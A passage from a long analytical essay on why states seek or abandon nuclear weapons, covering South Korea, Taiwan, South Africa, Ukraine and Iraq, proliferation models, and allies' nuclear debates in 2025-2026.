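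Park needed plutonium, but a 1956 agreement barred South Korea from reprocessing American reactor fuel without American consent. According to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024), his government approached American and Japanese companies for reprocessing technology in January 1972, but Washington objected. South Korea turned to France in May. It also asked Canada for heavy-water power reactors and a research reactor whose fuel would make it easier to obtain good plutonium. In April 1975 it signed a contract with a French company for a reprocessing plant.

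American officials began to learn of this in 1974. That July the embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior defence planners wanted to be able to produce nuclear weapons eventually. In November Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, received a report that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. The same month a French diplomat confirmed that France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. American intelligence first estimated that South Korea could have a weapon by 1980 if it broke its safeguards agreements. A study in January 1975 concluded that it could have weapons and missiles to carry them within ten years.

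In June 1975, six weeks after the fall of South Vietnam, Park told two American columnists that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. Lodal and Elliott, two officials on the National Security Council staff, warned Kissinger in a memorandum that a South Korean plant would lead North Korea to press its own allies for a similar capability.

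The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Seoul that August to cancel the plant. He could threaten that Congress would refuse a loan for Kori II, South Korea's second American-built power reactor, and that future nuclear cooperation was at risk. In return he could offer support for a reprocessing plant shared by several countries in the region. As Burr recounts, Seoul refused in September and again in October. Its ministers said the plant was for study, and that Japan was buying a much larger one from France without having joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea had ratified the treaty that spring, largely because Canada required it before selling a reactor. The Korean ambassador in Washington argued that the plant was too small to matter, but conceded the point was "devastating" when American officials replied that in a year it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough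 for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki.

Seoul could hold out only as long as France was willing to sell. A French official had told the Americans that there was little money in reprocessing sales and that France would accept a cancellation if someone compensated the company. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers, but he did not want to cancel the sale himself because Gaullist officials would resent his giving in to Washington. According to Choi and Lee, he asked President Ford to make Seoul withdraw, and meanwhile withheld his approval for construction. In December the French company told a Korean official why the project had stalled, and South Korea gave up the contract in January 1976.

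Choi and Lee think that Park's government was partly bargaining. It had signalled before January that it might stop, and it delayed while it discussed compensation. Ford assured Seoul that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay. If Park was bargaining, he gained little beyond what he had in 1975. Two rounds of talks in 1976 on further nuclear assistance produced no new cooperation agreement. In 1977 President Carter announced that he would withdraw American ground troops after all, a plan he shelved two years later.

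Lodal and Elliott had also warned that stopping the French sale would not change South Korea's reasons for wanting a bomb. Events partly supported this warning. Hayes and Moon, in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, date Park's effort from 1972 to 1978, so it continued for about two years after the French contract ended.

### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan started its nuclear weapons programme before South Korea did. *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, from Thinking Taiwan, traces the programme to China's nuclear test of 1964, after which Taiwan founded the Chungshan Institute, a military laboratory, to house it. Taiwan's leaders doubted that the American deterrent would prevent a nuclear attack on the island. They came to fear that the United States would abandon them only later, when President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972 and began to build a relationship with the government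 that claimed Taiwan.

That November, American intelligence concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device. The analysts doubted that it would actually test or stockpile weapons, since a bomb might provoke Beijing and would certainly endanger Taiwan's relationship with the United States. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) uses declassified cables to trace what happened next. Canada had sold Taiwan a research reactor of the same model that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 explosion. In October 1973, American officials learned that Taiwan was also talking to Belgian and French companies about a reprocessing plant.

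An American team visited Taiwan in November 1973 and warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk. The foreign minister assured them that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. By 1976 the Americans had conclusive evidence that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was secretly seeking reprocessing technology. Taiwan then promised in writing to give up all activities related to reprocessing, and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo repeated the promise to the American ambassador in person. Within months the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing.

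Early in 1977 someone, probably an international inspector, found an exit from the reactor's fuel pond that the safeguards did not cover. Spent fuel could have been removed that way, though nobody found that any had been. The Carter administration demanded that Taiwan shut down the reactor, give up enrichment and reprocessing, and hand its plutonium to the United States. Chiang accepted, and his officials told most of the institute's staff that the reactor was closed for routine maintenance. The next year another American team suspected secret enrichment work at the Chungshan Institute. Chiang renewed his promises but complained that Washington treated his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". The embassy nevertheless concluded in 1978 that Taiwan was keeping the weapons option open, according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

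At the start of 1979 the United States recognised Beijing and gave notice that it would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. A senior official in Taipei soon argued that Taiwan need not suffer by keeping its nuclear promises strictly. In the 1980s Taiwan again sought a nuclear capability. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) describes the aim as being able to build a device within months, without deciding to build one, which makes Taiwan a hedger.

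The attempt ended because Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA. He defected to the United States in January 1988, as Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. American officials then visited the institute and found a hot cell, a shielded room in which technicians can separate plutonium by remote control. Taiwan had not yet separated any. The United States made Taiwan dismantle the hot cell and shut down the reactor, and President Lee Teng-hui signed a new pledge.

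Taiwan broke or stretched nearly every promise it made before 1988, so American threats would have achieved little without inspectors and an informant. The weapons program ended eight years after the defense treaty with the United States had lapsed, which counts against the view that a protector's power over an ally comes from their alliance. The United States still had influence through arms sales, nuclear fuel and the unwritten possibility that it would defend the island.

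### When a state can get the bomb

The political scientists Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs have proposed a model that considers rivals and protectors as well as the state that wants the weapon. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), they conclude that only very powerful states and weak states without an ironclad guarantee of protection decide that the bomb is essential to their security. Monteiro summarises the argument by saying that a state needs both willingness and opportunity to acquire the bomb.

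A state is willing to build the bomb if the security it would gain outweighs the programme's expense and any penalties. The gain is large only when the state faces a grave threat and no ally reliably protects it. The state has the opportunity to build the bomb if nobody will stop it before it finishes. A rival may attack the programme, so the state needs either strong enough forces or a powerful ally to deter an attack. The ally, or patron, has its own interests and may also try to stop the programme. A government that can foresee this will not start a programme that it expects others to stop.

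A preventive strike makes sense for the rival when the harm it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of the attack. A simplified version of the condition is:

*(p − q) × H > C*

Here *p* is the chance that the state gets the bomb if the rival leaves it alone, and *q* is the chance that it gets one despite a strike. *H* is the harm the bomb would do to the rival's position, and *C* is the harm the rival would suffer from striking, including from any war that followed.

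Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 0.8, *q* is 0.3 and *H* is 100. The strike is worth 50 to the rival, which will attack if it expects to lose less than that. A weak state can inflict losses of 20 with its own forces, and a patron that joined the war would inflict another 80. Without a patron's help, the rival poses a danger of 60 to the weak state. A bomb would remove this danger, and the programme costs 20.

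| State | Gain from a bomb | Cost of programme | Rival's expected cost of striking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, no patron | 60 | 20 | 20 | Wants a bomb, but the rival would strike |
| Weak, patron 50% likely to help | 30 | 20 | 60 | Builds |
| Weak, patron 90% likely to help | 6 | 20 | 92 | Abstains |
| Strong, little threatened (danger of 5) | 5 | 20 | 100 | Abstains |

A weak state with a reliable patron could build a bomb without fear of attack, but the bomb would add too little to the protection it already has. A strong state could also build one safely, but it faces no threat that would justify the expense. Debs and Monteiro use this reasoning in *Nuclear Politics* to explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. They argue that states that are unthreatened or protected do not want them, while weak states without protection cannot get them. The American and Israeli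 strikes on Iran, which had no patron willing to fight for it, fit the case of the weak, unprotected state.

With these numbers, the state builds a bomb only if it thinks its patron is partly reliable, with a chance of help between 37.5 and about 67 per cent. Below that range the rival attacks, and above it the bomb is not worth the cost. The patron can discourage building by raising the chance of help from 50 to 70 per cent, which cuts the state's gain from 30 to 18, or by threatening penalties worth 15, which raise the cost of the programme from 20 to 35. Ford did both, in a sense, by promising to keep troops in South Korea while putting the Kori II loan at risk.

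This model explains much of what happened in Seoul and Taipei, and it improves on plain balance-of-power theory by explaining why a threatened state might be unable to respond. But nobody can measure how reliable an ally believes its patron to be. If scholars infer the ally's doubt mainly from its decision to begin a programme, the model has the same flaw that Sagan found in the security model. Taiwan after 1979 is a fairer test, because the loss of the treaty was public and came before the second attempt. The model fits that case, though Taiwan had also hedged while the treaty was in force.

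### Coercion, sanctions and guarantees

Most allies of the United States doubted its guarantee at some point. If such doubts make an ally want the bomb, protection alone can't explain why so many abstained. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), a study of West Germany, argues that a patron restrains its ally by threatening to abandon it if it seeks nuclear weapons and assuring it of protection if it complies. The threat works when the ally depends heavily on the patron for its defence. On Gerzhoy's account, West Germany kept its nuclear ambitions well into the 1960s, and American coercion contributed more to ending them than West German trust in NATO did.

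South Korea fits this pattern only partly. A November 1975 options paper published by the National Security Archive explicitly left out threats to the political and security relationship, and Kissinger chose this approach. Don Oberdorfer's *The Two Koreas* reports that in May 1976 the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told his South Korean counterpart that Washington would review its entire relationship with Seoul if it insisted on developing nuclear weapons. By then South Korea had already cancelled the French contract. Still, Park hardly needed to be told what he risked by defying the United States, and the archives may hold no record of a threat that both sides understood without stating it.

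Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that American sanctions work mainly by deterring governments from starting nuclear programmes. Sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of them credible. In his account, governments that depend on American trade or protection expect the penalties and never start, so those that do start are isolated regimes with little to lose. If sanctions deterred fifteen of twenty governments that would otherwise have begun, and failed to stop the other five, a count of only the sanctioned states would show five failures and no successes.

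To support this, Miller analysed data on states from 1950 to 2000 and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. Both depended heavily on the United States, and both began their nuclear programmes before the laws of the late 1970s, when they could reasonably expect to avoid punishment. They backed down as the penalties became clear. This account is persuasive for South Korea, but Taiwan resumed work in the 1980s, when it must have known how Washington would react. Taiwan may have thought it could avoid the penalty by stopping short of a weapon, in which case sanctions deterred it from building a bomb but not from trying to come close to one.

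Miller's argument is hard to check because a government that was deterred never started a programme that researchers could count. Solingen would also predict much the same pattern, since the export-minded leaders she expects to abstain are the ones whom sanctions would hurt most. The difference matters for policy because, if Miller is right, restraint could weaken once governments stopped believing that Washington would impose sanctions, even if they remained just as open to trade.

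Earlier statistical studies had reached conflicting results on whether alliances reduce proliferation. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber looked specifically at guarantees from nuclear-armed states and found that states receiving them were significantly less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. They also examined South Korea, where interest in a bomb rose when the American commitment looked weak.

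Great powers tend to give guarantees to the allies in most danger, so recipients should look more inclined than other states to want the bomb. Bleek and Lorber found the opposite despite this bias, which strengthens their result. But a guarantee comes with the patron's demands, inspectors, loans and threats, so comparing states with and without one measures the effect of the whole package. The comparison cannot settle whether Gerzhoy or the believers in reassurance are right about which part of the package keeps allies from seeking the bomb.

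### Allies reconsider in 2025 and 2026

American allies again have reason to doubt that the United States will protect them. The 2026 National Defense Strategy does not explicitly mention extended deterrence, the official term for the nuclear umbrella, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva (2026). In August President Trump ordered a reduction in joint exercises with South Korea, saying that they sent North Korea a "totally inappropriate and hostile" signal. Neither step cancels a treaty or withdraws troops, but even a partial withdrawal was enough to alarm Park in 1970, when one division left and two thirds of the troops remained.

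Most South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In a Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 people in late August, after Trump's order, 65 per cent were in favour and 30 per cent against, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026). Support was already high before the order. In March a Bloomberg report by Martin, Tirone and Doyle put it above three in four. These majorities have not produced a weapons programme. Respondents can favour a bomb without facing the consequences, but a South Korean government would have to weigh the loss of American protection and export markets.

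The talks that opened in the summer of 2026 on South Korean enrichment and reprocessing may matter more than the polls. They concern peaceful uses, and a 2015 agreement had already eased some restrictions. But in 1975 the United States spent months denying South Korea a small reprocessing plant because it considered a plutonium facility there dangerous even under inspection. If the talks succeed, South Korea would, with American consent, need less time to build a weapon after deciding to do so, and the United States would have less time to dissuade it.

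In Japan, the debate is about the three non-nuclear principles of 1967, under which it will not possess or produce nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi says they remain government policy. She has left open how they will appear in three security documents that the government plans to revise by the end of 2026, and the wording was still unsettled in late November (Asagiri, 2026, *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence*). Relaxing the third principle would let the United States bring its nuclear weapons into Japan, which would tie the two countries more closely together. Hosting nuclear weapons would also tie Finland and Lithuania more closely to the United States, and their leaders have moved towards lifting their bans on it.

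Europe has gone furthest, making decisions where Seoul and Tokyo have only debated, but its governments have also mostly looked for a protector. In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its number of warheads for the first time since 1992 and extend its protection to other European states. Nine countries, including Germany and Greece, have joined the arrangement. None of these decisions creates a new nuclear state. They also leave France's partners with the doubt that de Gaulle raised with Eisenhower about American protection. The partners cannot be sure that a French president would risk Paris to defend Berlin or Athens.

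No American ally had publicly decided to build a bomb by late November 2026. William Alberque, a former NATO arms-control official whom Martin and colleagues interviewed, fears a chain reaction: "If South Korea goes, Japan goes," and then Taiwan. Forecasters linked the same three countries in 1977. So far, the allies' behaviour fits Debs and Monteiro's model better than it fits a chain reaction, since a state that doubts one protector can try to bind it more closely or find another before it builds a bomb.

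The methods that stopped Park and Chiang may not work as well again. Brewer, Goldenberg and Rodgers argue in *Toward a More Proliferated World?* that declining American influence increases the pressure on states to hedge and weakens the rewards and penalties that once restrained them. In the example above, a patron that is 90 per cent likely to help removes 54 of the 60 units of danger its ally faces, so the ally has a great deal to lose if the patron leaves. A patron that is 10 per cent likely to help removes only 6. The loss of trade or fear of a rival's attack could still deter an ally that expected so little help, but an American threat to withdraw would have little effect.

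## South Africa and Ukraine: giving nuclear weapons up

South Africa had no protector when it built nuclear weapons, and it hoped they would help it gain one. It made six bombs and dismantled them in 1990 and 1991. Ukraine had thousands of Soviet weapons on its soil when it became independent in 1991, and it sent them to Russia. Belarus and Kazakhstan, which also inherited Soviet weapons, are the only other states that have given up nuclear arms. If a threat makes a state want the bomb, the end of the threat should make it willing to do without. South Africa roughly fits this pattern, but Ukraine disarmed while Russia was becoming more threatening.

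### Why South Africa built six bombs

South Africa's nuclear programme grew out of its mining industry. In 1971 the minister of mines approved a study of nuclear explosives for civil engineering, an idea the United States was also pursuing, and work began on a pilot plant to enrich uranium. In 1974 the head of government approved developing a nuclear explosive and a test site. This account comes from Stumpf (1995), who ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs. He says the purpose officially became military only in about 1977. However, the chronology in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* cites an American intelligence report that dates the change to 1973, and F. W. de Klerk, the president who ended the programme, dated it to 1974.

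The start date matters because the threat that South African leaders later cited appeared only after a 1974 coup in Portugal led the Portuguese to leave Angola and Mozambique. Soviet-backed Cuban troops began arriving in Angola in 1975 and eventually numbered 50,000. A weapons programme begun in 1973 would have preceded the threat used to justify it, which would fit Sagan's domestic model, while one begun in 1977 would fit the security model.

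Nobody had threatened South Africa with a nuclear attack. Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, later argued that the Soviets had the bomb and were in Angola, and that only international opinion stopped them from using it. Liberman (2001), in *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*, drew on dozens of interviews with policymakers and judged that the threat was remote and that nuclear deterrence was of limited use against it.

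South Africa's plan for its bombs, approved in April 1978, had three phases. At first the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would secretly tell the United States and perhaps other powers about the bombs. If they did not step in, it would announce that it had the bombs or test one underground. The government ruled out using them in battle because it expected massive retaliation, so they were meant mainly to frighten the United States into helping. The plan never went beyond the first phase, though in 1987 officials went back to inspect the test shafts in the Kalahari desert, which South Africa had abandoned ten years earlier after the Soviet Union spotted the site and alerted the Americans.

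Stumpf partly blames American pressure. In 1976 the United States refused to deliver fuel for a South African research reactor that was under international inspection, and kept the payment. A 1978 American law then blocked fuel for South Africa's first nuclear power station. He thinks these measures pushed the government towards the bomb and that the United States lost what little influence it had as a result. He has a stake in this account, and the programme already had a test site by August 1977, so the 1978 law can't have started it. But his point about influence is fair. American officials could threaten South Korea's reactor loan because they had not yet withdrawn it.

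The programme cost less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the exchange rate of 1995.

### Why South Africa dismantled them

By 1988 the bombs had not helped with the government's most pressing problems. Guerrillas of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against white minority rule, were still attacking, and the United States and other countries had imposed comprehensive sanctions. *1989 in South(ern) Africa* (Van Wyk and Möser, 2019) describes an unsigned memorandum of September 1988 in which the foreign ministry argued against Armscor, the state arms company, which wanted to keep developing the weapons. The ministry asked who a nuclear weapon could be used against in "the sparsely populated openness of Africa". It also warned that, under the three-phase plan, the superpowers might respond to South Africa revealing a bomb by attacking the country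 instead of rescuing it.

| Date | Events | Nuclear decisions |
|---|---|---|
| September 1985 | War in Angola, unrest at home | President P. W. Botha's government limits the arsenal to seven bombs |
| December 1988 | Accords provide for Namibia's independence and an end to foreign forces' part in the Angolan war | None |
| September 1989 | De Klerk is elected president | He orders a review |
| November 1989 | The Berlin Wall falls | He orders an end to the programme |
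| February 1990 | De Klerk frees the ANC leader Nelson Mandela | The enrichment plant closes |
| July 1991 | Talks with the ANC are under way | South Africa joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| December 1991 | The Soviet Union dissolves | None; the bombs are already gone |

The order of events fits the security model. The Cubans agreed to leave, and within a year South Africa gave up weapons it had justified by their presence. De Klerk told Möser that the change had "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of their arguments. But Botha stayed in office for eight months after the accords without ending the programme, whereas de Klerk ordered a review almost at once. Botha might have ended it eventually, as his government had asked for talks about joining the treaty in July 1988, but he had a stroke in January 1989. The end of the war made the bombs easy to give up, and the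 change of president best explains the timing.

South Africa decided to abandon the programme in 1989, two years before the Soviet Union collapsed. The collapse therefore explains less than people often suppose, although NTI, a Washington research organisation, lists it among the events that enabled the decision. The Berlin Wall also fell after de Klerk had told colleagues, in September 1989, that South Africa should sign the treaty.

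It is harder to judge how much the prospect of an ANC government mattered. De Klerk never gave it as a reason. Stumpf, who worked for him, thought he did not fear that the ANC would be irresponsible with the bombs, only that they would complicate an already complicated handover. But Niel Barnard, the head of intelligence, worried about the weapons reaching the ANC, particularly because Mandela was close to Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Officials of the Atomic Energy Corporation said in November 1989 that they wanted to join the treaty quickly in case the ANC took power. The government also destroyed about 12,000 documents. South African History Online says this was later explained as a way to keep any successor from rebuilding the technology. De Klerk was negotiating with the ANC and had good reason not to mention any fear of it inheriting the weapons, so his silence is weak evidence that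 he had no such fear.

The wish to rejoin the world economy also fits the dates and Solingen's argument about leaders who need foreign markets. The foreign minister, Pik Botha, told de Klerk that better relations with the world required freeing Mandela, then dismantling the bombs and joining the treaty. But the sanctions were a punishment for apartheid, and dismantling a secret arsenal could not have ended them, so the nuclear decision made economic sense only as part of the larger decision to end apartheid. Stumpf says the government had long thought joining the treaty would be worthless without political reform at home.

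De Klerk has also said that he had moral misgivings from the time he learned of the programme as a minister. The 1988 memorandum is better evidence for the norms model, because it was written in secret for other officials. It argued that the bomb would bring no national pride, since it would show how desperate the country had become, and that South Africa would gain more by becoming a respected member of the international community. The French government thought nearly the opposite in the 1950s. Liberman finds partial support for the security, bureaucratic and economic explanations. A firmer conclusion is hard to reach because the war ended, the president changed and reform began within a single year.

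Proving that the bombs were gone took longer than dismantling them. International inspectors needed nearly two years to reconstruct up to twenty years of production from the enrichment plant's records and more than 270 cylinders of leftover uranium, even though the government let them go almost anywhere. South Africa also kept its engineers and, until 1995, a larger enrichment plant for power-station fuel, so it remained a latent nuclear power after giving up its weapons.

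### What Ukraine inherited

On paper, independent Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), based on Ukrainian and American archives and interviews, lists 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 long-range bombers, 1,068 air-launched cruise missiles and 2,883 tactical weapons.

Ukraine could not fire the nuclear missiles on its territory. The presidents of the four former Soviet republics with long-range nuclear weapons were supposed to decide on any launch together by telephone, but only the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and a marshal in Moscow had the authority to order one. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, arranged a kind of veto, but it worked only if the general commanding the missiles in Ukraine chose to consult him. Rublee adds in *Ukraine and the Bomb*, published in The National Interest,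 that Ukraine relied on Soviet scientists for all the maintenance.

The weapons were of some potential use to Ukraine. Ukrainian factories had built the 46 newer missiles, the SS-24s, and other firms there made guidance systems and the devices that block unauthorised launches. Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control of the launch system range from six to eighteen months. The Ukrainian air force reportedly already held the bombers and cruise missiles.

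Maintaining a deterrent was the greater difficulty. The SS-24s could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres, which ruled out European Russia. The older SS-19s could reach Moscow, but they ran on toxic, corrosive fuel and would reach the end of their service life in 1998. The warheads would expire within five to ten years, and Ukraine had no warhead factory, enrichment plant or reprocessing plant. In 1993 its space agency estimated that building a guidance system for the SS-24s, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would together cost about $3 billion. The foreign ministry expected reprocessing the material from old warheads to cost another $400–500 million a year. All this was possible, but Ukraine's economy was in a dire state.

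### Mearsheimer's case for keeping the weapons

Mearsheimer (1993) argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that nuclear weapons were Ukraine's only reliable deterrent against Russia. He thought a conflict was likely because the two countries shared a long, unprotected border and a bitter history, they were already quarrelling over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet, and 11.5 million Russians lived in Ukraine. He argued that Ukraine could not match Russia's conventional forces, which were about three times as strong, and that no Western state would give it a meaningful security guarantee.

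He answered four objections. Critics said that a nuclear Ukraine would encourage other states to seek the bomb and damage the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He replied that insecurity drives states to the bomb, that a Russian reconquest of Ukraine would frighten Germany and Poland far more than Ukrainian missiles would, and that peace mattered more than the treaty. Others doubted that Ukraine could maintain a force able to survive an attack. He calculated that if a surprise attack destroyed every bomber and 90 per cent of the missiles, Ukraine would still have 18 missiles with 128 warheads, and that even 13 warheads on Russian cities would be devastating. Without the five SS-24s among those missiles, Ukraine would have 78 warheads, of which about eight would arrive at the same rate. That would still be a terrible retaliation, provided that Ukraine could launch the missiles.

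The other two objections were that Russia might attack before the arsenal was ready and that deterrence might fail. Mearsheimer granted that the Russians would "doubtless consider" a preventive war, but thought they could never be sure of stopping every warhead. He called relying on deterrence a Faustian bargain, but preferred it to a likely conventional war. In *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, published in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Steven Miller opposed a Ukrainian arsenal, though he granted that the promised gains in peace and security were "not trivial" and at first glance convincing.

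Mearsheimer also predicted that Ukraine would inevitably become a nuclear power, "irrespective of what the West does". Within eighteen months it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state. His forecast failed even though the hardest part of getting the bomb, making the warheads, was already done. He was right about the danger from Russia and the lack of a security guarantee, but he assumed that Ukraine's leaders would act on what he thought was the country's interest.

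### How Ukraine decided

In July 1990, before independence, Ukraine's parliament promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 had turned many Ukrainians against anything nuclear. There was also a security argument for disarmament from the start, because the diplomat who wrote the promise thought a country whose missiles depended on Moscow could never be fully independent of it.

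The threat from Russia then grew. In early 1992 Russian leaders claimed the Black Sea Fleet, and in May the Russian parliament declared the 1954 transfer of Crimea to Ukraine illegal. Kravchuk suspended the removal of tactical weapons for two months, and the Ukrainian parliament began to demand security guarantees. In November 1993 it agreed to eliminate only 42 per cent of the warheads and made the rest conditional on guarantees and payment.

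Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that Ukraine was bargaining, not trying to build a deterrent. When Kravchuk's Defence Council met the country's nuclear experts in April 1992, they mostly discussed how to dismantle missiles safely and who would pay. Some members of parliament wanted to keep the SS-24s for a while. Only one prominent figure, a former missile commander, spoke of deterrence, and he wanted to share the missiles with Russia. The foreign ministry expected a nuclear Ukraine to face sanctions and isolation, and possibly the collapse of its nuclear power industry, which supplied about 30 per cent of the country's energy and ran on Russian fuel. Sinovets and Budjeryn don't think these penalties fully explain Ukraine's choice, since India, Pakistan and North Korea started with less and put up with similar ones. They conclude that Ukrainian leaders were not used to thinking of nuclear weapons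 as a deterrent.

That conclusion is somewhat too simple. It relies partly on interviews that Kravchuk and others gave 25 years later, and many records remain secret. A government that estimates the cost of a warhead factory has also at least considered the option. Mearsheimer's argument interested some Ukrainian members of parliament too. When a campaign group gave members translations of both *Foreign Affairs* articles, they asked for seventy more copies of his and none of Miller's. But nobody has produced evidence of an order to take control of the missiles, and the chief of the general staff said he never received one.

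### The Budapest Memorandum

In January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Ukraine would receive full compensation for the nuclear material in its warheads. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December, the United States, Britain and Russia pledged to respect Ukraine's "independence, sovereignty and existing borders" (quoted in Res Publica's *The Nuclear Message from Russia to the Rest of the World*) and not to threaten or use force against Ukraine except in self-defence. They also agreed to consult if questions arose about these commitments. They would seek help for Ukraine from the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons.

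Ukraine's parliament had asked for guarantees, but the country received what the Americans called assurances. The document containing them fell short of a full treaty (Common Dreams, 2022) and committed no one to fight for Ukraine. Russia broke its pledges when it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain did not break theirs by staying out of the fighting.

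### What the invasions prove

The memorandum did not deter Russia from invading, and Mearsheimer had judged the danger well. But the invasions do not prove that keeping the weapons would have prevented war. To deter Russia with them, Ukraine would have had to gain control of the missiles, get through the months before they were usable, replace them when they wore out, and convince Moscow that it would use them.

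Nobody knows whether Russia would have attacked in those first months. Under the model of preventive strikes, Russia had strong reason not to attack a country with over a thousand warheads and a large share of the old Soviet army, which supports Mearsheimer. But Russia had easier ways to put pressure on Ukraine. It could have stopped servicing the warheads, cut off reactor fuel or appealed to the loyalty of the missile crews, and the United States would probably have taken Russia's side.

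A working arsenal might well have prevented the full invasion of 2022, but it is less clear that it would have saved Crimea, since a threat to destroy Moscow over a peninsula seized with little fighting is hard to believe. Britain's nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from taking the Falklands in 1982, and Martin and colleagues note that India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, exchanged airstrikes in 2025. Budjeryn's view is also mixed. According to a review in Current (2023), her book defends disarmament as right for both Ukraine and the world, while VCDNP's *Inheriting the Bomb* reports her saying that the present war has made the deterrent value of nuclear weapons clear. These views are consistent, because Russia's arsenal has helped to keep Western armies out of Ukraine, but Ukraine had no easy way to get one like it.

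Yuriy Kostenko, who led the parliamentary group on disarmament, makes the more modest criticism that Ukraine could have got a better deal, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*. Ukraine could quite plausibly have got more money, but it is harder to see who would have given it a binding security guarantee in 1994.

### Whether other governments have drawn the lesson

Many officials expected Russia's invasion of Ukraine to persuade other states to seek nuclear weapons. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said in 2022 that the invasion sent "the worst possible message" to any country considering them. The evidence for this prediction is mostly what people have said, rather than steps states have taken to acquire weapons.

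Ukrainian support for becoming a nuclear state again rose to 49 per cent in late 2014, from a previous high of 33 per cent in 1994. Members of parliament proposed leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Ukraine stayed in. According to a 2023 Brookings assessment, Ukraine is unlikely to seek the bomb because it lacks the plants to make fissile material and would risk losing Western support and its chance of joining the European Union.

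Elsewhere, Martin and colleagues found governments debating the bomb more openly in 2026, usually citing Libya, Ukraine and Iran as warnings. American allies have other reasons for the debate, including doubts about Washington, so it is hard to say how much of it Ukraine caused. *Putin's Invasion of Ukraine Won't Set Off a Nuclear Scramble*, an article excerpt published by History News Network, notes that Western forces also helped to overthrow the leaders of Iraq and Libya after both countries had abandoned their programmes. It finds no evidence that either event led another state to seek nuclear weapons, and says the war in Ukraine has increased demand for American protection. The number of nuclear states has not changed since 2014, but twelve years is a short time to judge by, and a new programme would probably be secret.

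The lesson may have more effect on states that already have the bomb. According to Martin and colleagues, Kim Jong Un refused to give up his nuclear weapons, which he regarded as protection against Gaddafi's fate. Gaddafi's death may help explain why North Korea will not disarm, though not why it armed, since it tested its first bomb five years before he fell. Stumpf concluded from the experience of his own country, South Africa, that a state gives up the bomb once the threat that led it to arm has gone and a leader decides to act. Ukraine is the exception because it disarmed under a growing threat. Any government that asks a nuclear state to do the same will now have to offer more than assurances.

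## Iraq and Libya: states that tried and failed

Kim Jong Un wanted to avoid Muammar Gaddafi's fate, but Gaddafi never had a bomb to give up. His government tried for about thirty years to get one. Saddam Hussein's Iraq tried for about ten, with thousands of staff and many foreign suppliers. If Waltz was right that nobody can stop a determined state, and if the bomb becomes easier to build as knowledge and equipment spread, at least one of these programmes should have succeeded.

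### The reactor Israel bombed

Iraq signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and began to consider nuclear weapons about two years later, fearing that Israel had them. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Iraq asked France for a type of reactor well suited to producing plutonium. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor that was much less suitable. Saddam, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". In April 1979 Israeli agents blew up parts for the reactor at a French factory. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before it started operating.

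Israel claimed that bombing the reactor had set Iraq back by at least ten years, as Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, and former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak later put the delay at up to fifteen. Reiter thinks the best case for a long delay is Jeremy Tamsett's argument that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which it still had not mastered when the Gulf War began in 1991.

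Reiter doubts that the strike delayed Iraq much. Estimates of how long the reactor would have needed to produce enough plutonium for one bomb ranged from about a year (Israeli figures) to between ten and thirty years (American congressional researchers). French technicians worked at the site every day, and international inspectors visited. Making plutonium would also have used so much extra fuel that France would have noticed and could have stopped supplying it.

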